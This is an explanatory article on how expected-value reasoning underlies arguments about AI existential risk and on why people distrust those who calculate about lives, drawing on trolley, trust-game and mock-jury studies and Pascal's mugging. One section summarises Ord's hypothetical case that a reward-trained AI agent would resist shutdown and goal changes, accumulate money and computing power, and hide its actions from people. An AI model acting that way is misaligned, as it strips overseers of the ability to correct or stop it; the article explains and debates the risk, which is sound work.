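# Public suspicion of expected-value reasoning and the reception of AI risk arguments

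## What is expected-value reasoning, and which arguments about AI risk use it?

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who reasons this way chooses, or argues for, the option with the highest expected value, and makes the numbers explicit. Insurers and government economists routinely reason this way. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers has applied the same arithmetic to the survival of humanity, and several have concluded that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is among the greatest dangers humanity faces. Many journalists, politicians and other philosophers have been suspicious of that conclusion because they distrust the arithmetic, distrust the people doing it, or do not believe in the danger.

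Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300,000 × 0.001, or $300. If an insurer charges $400 for cover, a household that cared only about expected money would decline. Most households buy the policy anyway, and sensibly, because losing the house would hurt them more than a thousand times as badly as losing $400. The usual way to account for this is to multiply the probability by how much the outcome matters instead of by its price. People disagree about what counts as value, where the probabilities come from and, when the outcomes are lives instead of dollars, whose lives to count.

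### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. It began in Oxford around 2009 to 2011. Toby Ord, a philosopher there who worked on the ethics of global health, found that his own money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as it could for him. In 2009 he, the physician Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) reports more than £1 billion in lifetime pledges and describes effective altruism as a wider movement that Ord helped to start. The movement initially compared charities. A typical benchmark, used in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), is about $4,000 for each life saved by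 insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. In *‘Longtermism’*, MacAskill (2019) recalls that he first proposed the word in October 2017 for a stronger claim, that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter more than anything else about those actions. He later called that claim "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for the milder view. He did this partly because he guessed that most people would find the milder view attractive, whereas even proponents of the strong view found it unintuitive, and he expected "a lot of pushback" if "longtermism" came to mean the strong view.

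An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, and applied the term to those that are both global and terminal. Examples include a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. The risk of a war or plague that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild is usually called a catastrophic risk instead. Ord shifted his focus from poverty to existential risk slowly and, he writes, reluctantly, because the future seemed so much more abstract than present suffering.

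### Astronomical stakes

One argument for reducing AI risk multiplies a very small change in probability by a very large number of future lives. It descends from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which was not specifically about AI. The paper estimated how many people the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies could support. On its most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that the chance of settling them at all matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. By his calculation, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

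The calculation that critics like to quote came a decade later. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life or, at roughly a century each, 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose now that some action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, and so:

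10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

An action whose effect nobody could ever detect is therefore worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom then estimated that if minds can run on computers, the future could hold 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even giving this figure only a 1% chance of being right, he calculated that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰, ten billion times more, but the error doesn't change his conclusion. That such a large error makes no difference could be seen as a strength of this style of argument or as a problem with it.

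These arguments depend on several assumptions. The value of lives must add up, so that two are worth twice as much as one. A life must count equally whenever it is lived, even if the person will exist only because of choices made today. It must be possible to estimate how much an action changes the odds, and a probability must keep its full proportional weight however small it is. Bostrom presented his assumptions about the value of lives as simplifications, and conceded in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. The best known is Pascal's mugging, in which expected-value reasoning seems to require an absurd choice because of a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion survives most changes to their moral assumptions, but they say it may depend on how very small probabilities are treated.

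Their own estimates show why, ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. The largest scenario outweighs all the others. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the galaxy adds 10³² lives to the expected total.

An earlier version of that paper applied the method to AI in a passage that the critical essay *against longtermism* quotes. In the example, a donor named Shivani has $10,000 to give. If $1 billion of well-targeted grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and there will be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people, then the grants would save 10¹⁰ expected lives. Shivani's share would save 100,000, while the same money spent on bednets would save two or three. The comparison depends on the 0.001% figure, which is an assumption.

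Bostrom used such sums to suggest, as a rule of thumb, that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Not all longtermists accept this rule. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, rejects it, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-run future have comparable expected value.

In these arguments, the tiny quantity is the difference one action makes to the risk. Bostrom did not think the risk itself was tiny. He wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% for existential risk from all causes this century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question, though they relied heavily on subjective judgment. If the risk is that high, the case for reducing it can be made without counting future generations.

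### Ordinary odds and living people

Ord's chapter on AI, reposted online as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, cites a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine learning researchers. Half of those who answered put the chance that the long-run impact of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5% or more. If we take the risk to be 5% and assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives. A programme that reduced the risk to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't count future generations or rely on extreme probabilities. Saving as many lives with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $32 billion, even if they remained equally effective at that scale.

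MacAskill's post explaining the term "longtermism" acknowledges that someone who thinks extinction this century is likely, and that people can do a lot about it, has reason enough to act for the present generation's sake. Bostrom had made the calculation for living people as early as 2003. In a sudden extinction, each of the roughly six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. That would be a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk became "very important but not completely dominating". This result is much more modest than the one he reached by counting the future lives the stars could support. But he added that if some people now living had even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy a settled galaxy, their own interests would make the stakes astronomical again.

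The weak point is the probability estimate. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He warned readers not to treat his figures as precise, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found even that margin surprisingly confident and suggested that uncertainty of orders of magnitude might still be warranted. Ord replies to sceptics that the exact figure matters less than it seems, since a risk of 1 in 100 would still be a global priority. He has a point even if only people alive today are counted, since one per cent of 8 billion is 80 million.

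Counting only the living does not always favour caution, however. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that building it kills everyone at once, then building it lengthens the average life whenever

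(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would drop to a third. This compares building at once with never building at all. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting becomes worthwhile in many cases, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The author of the 10-million-year delay thus arrived, by the same kind of multiplication, at a case for accepting a good deal of danger. What changed was the list of people in the sum.

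Bostrom was partly arguing against the analogy between AI development and Russian roulette, a comparison several writers have made. He cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of the field's most widely used textbook, as one of them. The analogy belongs with arguments based on ordinary odds and people alive today, since a one-in-six chance of death is frightening even without considering future generations. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk surgery.

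### Arguments without multiplication

Some arguments for worrying about AI risk don't calculate expected value. They rest on how AI systems work, on failures that people have already observed, or on a general duty of care. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, starts with one of the simplest, which is that only a civilisation that survives can go on to solve its other problems.

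Ord's chapter explains how an AI agent could come to resist human control. Developers can train an agent with a reward function, which specifies the results it is rewarded for. Human values are too complex and subtle to write out by hand, and nobody yet knows how to infer them fully from behaviour, so an agent trained this way would pursue a flawed version of them. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then have reason to resist shutdown, because it would collect no reward while switched off. For similar reasons it would resist changes to its goals, gather money and computing power, and hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it. Ord argues that it would not need a robot body, since the most destructive people in history worked mainly by persuading others.

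A sceptic who rejects this argument has to reject at least one of its steps, and Ord concedes that researchers may prevent one from happening, by patching each problem or by building AI differently. He calls the case "clearly speculative", more so than the case for any other major risk in his book. In 2020 he had no observed failures of the relevant kind to cite, and he said that no existing system could do any of these things.

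Ord appealed to precaution instead, using a story from the early days of nuclear physics. When Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard first discussed whether an atomic bomb was possible, both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Ord saw the same split at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where half the participants used "conservative" to mean allowing for slow progress and half used it to mean allowing for a quick onset of the risk.

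Russell has also argued this way. His best-known warning is about machines that competently pursue badly specified objectives, and 70% of the researchers in the 2016 survey agreed with his broad argument. The recent work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for some two decades, is the furthest from the astronomical sums. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, treats disaster as almost certain and calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, according to Bostrom's summary. If disaster is almost certain, the case for preventing it hardly needs an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky has shown concern for scale in the past, though. In a 2008 passage that Bostrom quotes, he complained that people who would never hurt a child hear about human extinction and wonder whether the species deserves to survive.

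Some arguments mix precaution with expected value. Bostrom observes that an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it, which sounds like precaution, but he then advises staying out if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit. The same article also gives reasons that need no arithmetic, including loyalty to the human future as a shared project, an idea from the philosopher Robert Adams, and a duty to hand on what earlier generations left. Bostrom used astronomical stakes, ordinary odds and non-numerical reasons within a few pages. Ord dedicated *The Precipice* to "the trillions to come" and to the seven billion then alive, but his chapter on AI depends on neither number. A critic who quotes the 10¹⁶ lives quotes Bostrom fairly, but leaves most of his case, and nearly all of Russell's, unanswered.

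### The calculation, the people and the risk

Hostility to these arguments can have three different targets: the calculation, the people who calculate, and the claim that the risk is real.

People may distrust expected-value reasoning as a method because they think that lives do not add up like money, that merely possible people have no claim on the living, or that no one should act on a probability of a billionth of a billionth. These objections apply most strongly to arguments from astronomical stakes. They apply less to the estimate of 8 million expected lives, which resembles the cost-benefit analyses governments already do, and hardly at all to the argument that a machine with the wrong goals would resist shutdown.

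Distrust of the people who make these arguments concerns their motives, honesty and power. The standard example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, writes that effective altruism let him hide his fraud behind an appearance of virtue. The arithmetic in these arguments is the same whoever does it, but the probabilities are mostly personal judgments, and an outsider who cannot check them has to decide how far to trust the people who made them. Doubts about those people's character can therefore be a reasonable ground for discounting the probabilities, though they don't affect whether an AI system would behave as Ord describes.

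Someone can disbelieve in AI risk and still fully accept expected-value reasoning, because the disbelief is a view about the world. An economist who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at zero calculates an expected loss of zero, however many lives are at stake. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni expressed disbelief when he called the warnings "very much a fringe argument", and Ord answered him with evidence about what other researchers thought, without appealing to future generations. A voter may fear AI a great deal, have no patience with effective altruists, and never have seen the expected-value calculation.

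## Why do people distrust those who calculate about lives?

Much of the experimental evidence on trust in people who calculate about lives comes from a story about a runaway trolley. The trolley is about to kill five workers, and Adam is standing on a footbridge over the track beside a very large stranger. He can save the workers only by pushing the stranger off, so that the stranger's body stops the trolley. Researchers tell participants what another person thinks Adam should do and measure how much participants trust that person. Every outcome in the dilemma is certain, so it doesn't involve an expected-value calculation. But someone who would push the stranger has accepted an assumption behind the arguments from astronomical stakes, that the value of lives can be added together.

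### Trusting someone who would push

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, put this dilemma to 195 Americans. Each participant read the views of two other people. One thought Adam should push because it is better to save five lives than one. This is a consequentialist judgment, meaning that only an act's results make it right or wrong. The other made the deontological judgment that killing people is wrong even if it has good results. Participants rated the consequentialist as much less moral (d = 1.1) and less trustworthy (d = 1.07). Here d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the spread of individual ratings. Psychologists usually count 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

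In a second experiment, 219 participants also played a trust game, in which a player can send a partner any part of 30 cents. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner then decides how much to give back. Participants sent 63% of the money to the person who would not push and 40% to the person who would (d = 0.73), although the money in this round was imaginary. Given a choice of partner, 80% preferred the one who would not push.

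The whole series involved more than 2,400 participants, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2016). In FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one replication attempt, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, and classifies it as successful.

Everett and colleagues found that the minority of participants who approved of pushing did not favour others who approved. In the trust game, they even expected the person who would not push to return more money. This counts against the explanation that people simply trust those who agree with them, which would otherwise fit the results, since more than 70% of the participants in both experiments opposed pushing. The penalty shrank when participants learned that the consequentialist had found the decision difficult, and it disappeared when the harmful act broke no implicit social contract,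 or honoured one. In one story, an injured soldier about to be captured asks his comrades to kill him so that he will escape torture. Participants put more trust in people who would do it than in people who would leave him.

Bostyn and Roets later doubted that the original finding was general. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) used a different story, about gas leaking into a hospital ward near a battlefront. A doctor can vent it into a room where a single soldier is on guard. The researchers had a journal approve their plan before they collected data, and they wrote 32 versions of the story, varying details such as whether the gas was lethal and how many patients were in danger. Each participant played trust games with four partners who would vent the gas and four who would not.

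Most participants would have vented the gas themselves, and overall they trusted partners who would do the same. Participants' own views made a large difference to whom they trusted. Out of ten credits, those who favoured venting gave about 2.7 more to partners who shared their view than to those who did not, while participants who opposed it gave about 1.5 more to partners who also opposed it. The details of the story mattered much less, though trust in partners who would vent the gas was somewhat higher when the gas was lethal and when more patients stood to benefit. The final sample included only 930 of the 1,400 participants because many failed a comprehension question that the researchers later thought was confusing. The main results were the same with everyone included.

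Bostyn and colleagues found the same division in a pilot study that used the footbridge dilemma, and in data that Everett's group published after 2016. It does not appear in the first footbridge experiments, so the disagreement isn't fully settled. But on the larger and more recent evidence, people distrust someone who counts lives only when they reject the conclusion that person reaches.

### Strangers before family

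The footbridge dilemma tests only one part of consequentialist thinking, the willingness to harm some people to benefit more people. Psychologists call this instrumental harm. Another part is impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight, without favouring one's own family or country. A donor who buys bednets for strangers overseas practises impartial beneficence without harming anyone.

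Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, tested how people judge such a donor. In one story, a grandmother, Susan, wins $2,000. She can give it to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets or to her grandson, whose car needs repairs. In another, an engineer, Janet, can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. Each of the 192 participants read one story with one of its possible endings. Of those who read about Susan, 81% thought she should help her grandson.

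Across the two stories, participants thought the woman who helped strangers was much less loyal (d = 1.61), less warm (d = 0.81), more strategic in her motives (d = 0.91) and a worse prospective friend (d = 0.87) than the woman who helped her relative. Yet they considered her just as moral and altruistic, and thought she would make a better president (d = 0.42). This is fairly close to a test of how people see a donor who maximises impact. But Susan also passes over her own grandson, so the experiment can't separate dislike of her reasoning from dislike of her disloyalty.

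A second experiment, with 953 participants and real money, directly compared the two kinds of dilemma. This time participants judged someone who had said what the character in the story should do. The table shows how they judged people who gave the consequentialist answer, compared with people who gave the other one.

| | Sacrificing one person to save more | Helping strangers instead of a relative |
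|---|---|---|
| Moral character | worse (d = 1.04) | no difference |
| Loyalty | worse (d = 1.01) | worse (d = 1.15) |
| As a friend | worse (d = 1.00) | worse (d = 0.50) |
| As a political leader | worse (d = 0.22) | better (d = 0.26) |
| Money sent in the trust game | less (d = 0.23) | no difference |

People's behaviour with money differed much less than their opinions. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the small gap in payments came from a story about testing a vaccine on unwilling lab assistants. The footbridge dilemma produced no gap. Everett and colleagues suggest this may be because people who regularly take online surveys have seen it too often.

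In a much larger test, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) presented almost 24,000 people in 22 countries with dilemmas about COVID-19. Some involved instrumental harm, such as denying ventilators to older patients so that younger ones could have them. Others involved impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever it would do the most good instead of keeping it for a country's own citizens. Leaders who endorsed instrumental harm lost trust, and leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence gained it. This held both for what participants said and for how they acted when their choices had real consequences. Both kinds of leader were trying to do the most good overall, so that aim can't explain the distrust.

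### What calculation signals

Everett's group explains the penalty through partner choice. People look for friends, spouses and colleagues who will keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. Someone who believes that stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. The 2018 paper gives the example of a consequentialist who would steal your new laptop, sell it and give the money to save poor children's lives. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that if he takes a consequentialist position, other people can't trust him, because a situation may arise in which he decides to break the rule with them.

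Refusing to push may also show that a person finds it hard to hurt others. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people who endorse sacrificing one person to save many are, on average, less averse to harming others in everyday situations where doing so serves no greater good.

Calculating before helping someone may lower trust even when the person then does the right thing. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this with two economic games. In one, players could look up what helping another person would cost them before deciding. In the other, the researchers timed how long players spent considering the cost. Players were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these players more than those who checked the cost before helping, and the uncalculating players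 were in fact more trustworthy.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a mathematical model that suggests why doing a great deal of good may not overcome this distrust. In the model, people contribute to a shared project partly because observers will later trust them for it. A contribution earns trust by showing that the contributor is willing to make sacrifices. The conditions that sustain this behaviour do not depend on how much the public benefits, and the results hold even if the benefit is zero. Expected-value reasoning, by contrast, depends on the size of the benefit. If people judge character as the model describes, an advocate gains no trust by multiplying the number of lives saved by a thousand.

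The suspicion may not be accurate. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* repeated the trust game with a variant of the footbridge story and measured how much money people actually returned. Participants expected more from those who refused the sacrifice, but those people were no more trustworthy than anyone else. Jordan's players revealed something by helping without checking how much it would cost them, whereas people give up nothing by stating an opinion about an imaginary trolley. It may therefore be reasonable to infer something from how a person treats a real commitment, but much less so from their views on a thought experiment.

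People can distrust those who calculate about lives and still think them competent. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that participants associated consequentialist answers with competence and deontological answers with warmth. The 2018 experiments do not support the link between consequentialism and competence. Participants thought people who would sacrifice one to save many were slightly less competent (d = 0.29), and they saw no difference in competence when the choice was between strangers and a relative.

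### A price on a life

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has proposed a different reason for the hostility. Many people treat some things, including human life, as sacred, and find it offensive even to consider exchanging them for money. He calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million on a transplant for a small boy and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between two dying children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

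Car manufacturers have faced this distrust in court. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reviews the cases, beginning with the Ford Pinto. In the 1970s Ford compared the costs and benefits of a safer fuel tank, valuing each burn death at $200,000. It found that the change, at $11 a car, would cost $137.5 million and bring benefits of only $49.6 million. Ford had prepared the analysis in anticipation of a government regulation, and it concerned fires after rollovers, but lawyers used it in a case about a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million.

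In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire in one of its cars. The plaintiffs had a 1973 company memo that put the value of preventing such fires at $2.20 per new car, while a safer tank would have cost $8.59. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. There was a similar unease in the memo, which described a human fatality as "really beyond value".

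Viscusi, an economist who favours cost-benefit analysis, objects mainly to the companies' numbers. Both used $200,000 per death, based on what courts awarded bereaved families for lost income. Economists usually measure how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, which at the time of the General Motors trial implied about $7 million per life. At that value, the safer tank was worth $77 a car, and a sound calculation would have supported installing it, as the jurors wanted.

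*Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reports an experiment on whether a sound calculation would protect a company. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle and $4 million per life saved. The company had kept the old design, people had burned to death, and the courts had already awarded their families compensation. Participants then said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi later tested two more versions with another 206 people.

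| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | no lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of other safety improvements such studies had led to | 76% | $1 million |

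The third row describes the kind of expected-value calculation governments do. Ten lives at $3 million each come to $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost. Yet the company that followed the regulator's method faced the highest typical award. Most people wanted to punish the company anyway, so the calculation didn't make them more likely to do so, but it did make them want to punish it more severely.

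These results are less secure than the table suggests. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) reviewed a book that collected this and related experiments, research that ExxonMobil partly sponsored. Feigenson noticed that the difference in awards between companies that had done an analysis and those that had not was not statistically significant by the usual standard. He still found the participants' judgments hard to justify, and MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the finding for the sake of argument. Both were more interested in what caused it.

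Viscusi argued that the company's own figure anchored the $10 million award. Jurors who want to tell a company that it puts too low a value on life have to name a larger number than the one it used. He also blamed hindsight, because after an accident people compare a few hundred dollars with a known victim and forget how unlikely the accident was. MacCoun replied that hindsight could not easily explain the difference, since participants in every version knew that people had died. He thought the results might instead reflect a real conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. Feigenson added that a story about a car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis would remind many Americans of the Pinto. Participants may also have assumed that the company was weighing lives against its profits.

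The last row of the table fits that suggestion. In that version, the company said earlier analyses had led it to reinforce its doors and add stability controls, and that in this case the money might save more lives elsewhere. When participants could see that both sides of the comparison involved safety, the median award fell back to its level with no analysis. Professional experience may help too. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared jury-eligible citizens with a sample of state judges and found that the judges made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to insist on zero risk.

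### From cars and trolleys to catastrophe

The experiments leave out much of what people encounter in an argument about AI risk. Ford and General Motors used numbers to justify leaving a danger in place, while most people who make expected-value arguments about AI use them to ask for more protection. Toby Ord's case for taking a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe seriously doesn't require sacrificing one person to save others. Of the attitudes psychologists have tested, it most resembles impartial beneficence. If those results carry over, the public should find someone like Ord a little cold but no less moral than other people, and should be quite willing to see him in a position of authority. But the strangers in the experiments were all alive, and none of these studies asked participants to judge someone who gives equal weight to people who may never exist.

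Some expected-value arguments come closer to instrumental harm. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the arithmetic could justify sacrificing a great many living people for a tiny reduction in risk, and a listener may reasonably wonder whether the speaker would accept that sacrifice. Nick Bostrom's 2026 calculation, in which a large chance of killing everyone can be worth taking for much longer lives, more closely resembles the footbridge and Pinto cases. The experiments give some reason to expect listeners to distrust people who argue this way, particularly listeners who reject the conclusion.

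The measures are also limited. Participants sent money, rated possible friends and set damages, but they did not say whether they would believe a factual warning from the person they were judging. Someone can think a colleague is cold and still leave the building when she says it is on fire. The trolley studies did not vary the probability of the outcomes either, so they can't show whether people object to acting on very small chances.

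One of the mock-jury experiments varied the likelihood of an accident and the number of people it would kill. As Feigenson describes it, participants read about an airline that had left a defect unrepaired. The repair would have cost more than the expected losses from an accident, so by the standard cost-benefit test the airline was not negligent. In one version there was a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would kill 29 people, and in another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one that would kill 290. The expected number of deaths is 0.00029 in both. Across all versions, 84% of participants voted for punitive damages, and they gave too little weight to how unlikely the accident was. Assigning blame after a crash is easier than paying to prevent one, but the participants still wanted more protection against a rare disaster than an expected-value calculation would have given them.

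## Does concern about AI rest on tiny chances of enormous stakes?

A common objection to expected-value arguments about AI is that they work like a swindle. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the swindle as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring him ten times that amount the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep his promise. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which ought to make the bet worth taking at those odds. Pascal still refuses, because he finds it much harder to believe that the man would pay him 20,000 livres than 100.

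The mugger then changes his story. He comes from the Seventh Dimension, he says, and can use magic to give Pascal as many extra days of happy life as he likes. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Losing the wallet would cost him the equivalent of one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days, so Pascal's expected gain is:

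10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal cannot find an error in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet. He would have lost it even if he had assigned a lower probability to the mugger's promise, because the mugger could have offered him more days of life to compensate.

The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary digits. Yudkowsky worried that, although a person would laugh at the stranger, the threat might override every other consideration for an AI built to maximise expected value.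 He wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars," but he had no solution and invited philosophers to look for one.

Every response to Pascal's mugging has a drawback. Someone can put a ceiling on value, so that a quadrillion happy days are worth barely more than a trillion, but then large numbers of lives stop mattering much too. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold makes the answer depend on how one divides up a risk. Crossing a road once without looking will almost certainly do no harm, but a person who ignored that small chance at every crossing would run a serious risk over a lifetime. Pascal's first defence, believing a promise less the larger it gets, works well against ordinary con men, but Yudkowsky saw why it is hard to turn into a general rule. A few symbols can describe a number larger than the count of atoms in the universe, so a claim about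 an enormous number can be almost as simple as a claim about a modest one, and by some standard measures almost as probable.

### A weekend at Google

The comparison with AI risk reached a wide audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on an effective altruism conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews praised the movement's work on global poverty and factory farming but worried about the growing enthusiasm for AI research. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

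When Matthews doubted that anyone could reduce the danger, people commonly replied that 10⁵² future lives were at stake, so even a minute chance of success would outweigh everything done for the poor. He answered that, by the same reasoning, you should give $10 to a wizard who says humanity will go extinct unless you pay him to cast a spell. *My expected value is bigger than yours*, a 2021 blog post, reprinted the passage six years later.

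Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, might cut the odds of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the donation would save an expected 10³⁵ lives under the first figure and far less than one under the second. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was right.

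The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), arguing that nobody should use 10⁻⁶⁶ as the probability of a real event. To show how small it is, he described an AI researcher who has just won the lottery twice in a row and then, in one particular second, is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all on the day a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie. Alexander multiplied the probabilities and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure for the donation. He concluded that people may have to invent their probabilities but can still check them against common sense.

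Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* complained that Matthews gave only a paragraph of reasons for doubting that safety research could work. Carey argued that someone who is merely unsure whether human-level AI is possible should put the chance nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵. That is reasonable when the question is whether a technology is possible, but it doesn't establish what a $1,000 donation achieves, as one commenter pointed out under Carey's post. Nobody would give such a donation a 25% chance of success, but the lowest reasonable figure is much less clear. Alexander's tornado example has the same limitation, since it rules out an absurdly low number without supporting any particular higher one.

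Both replies also said that Matthews had attacked an argument that people concerned about AI seldom relied on. Carey said that MIRI had rejected it years earlier. But Matthews had reported what people said to him, and the same commenter, who had also been at the conference, remembered hearing similar things. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism seem to have recognised the problem. In *Effective altruism is a big tent* they wrote that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible", and that effective altruists focused on AI were a minority.

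### Errors in the astronomical sum

Bostrom had already made the argument that critics attack, calculating that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. A Pascal's mugging can also work without any claim to magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute but real chance that an everyday act will affect it.

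In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen considers what would happen if everyone paid. Con artists claiming to be aliens would take the planet's resources, leaving nothing for a real alien in need. It is therefore sensible to ask the stranger for evidence. It is fair to ask people who warn about AI for evidence too, but they then have to show that the danger is reasonably likely, which the argument from astronomical stakes was supposed to make unnecessary.

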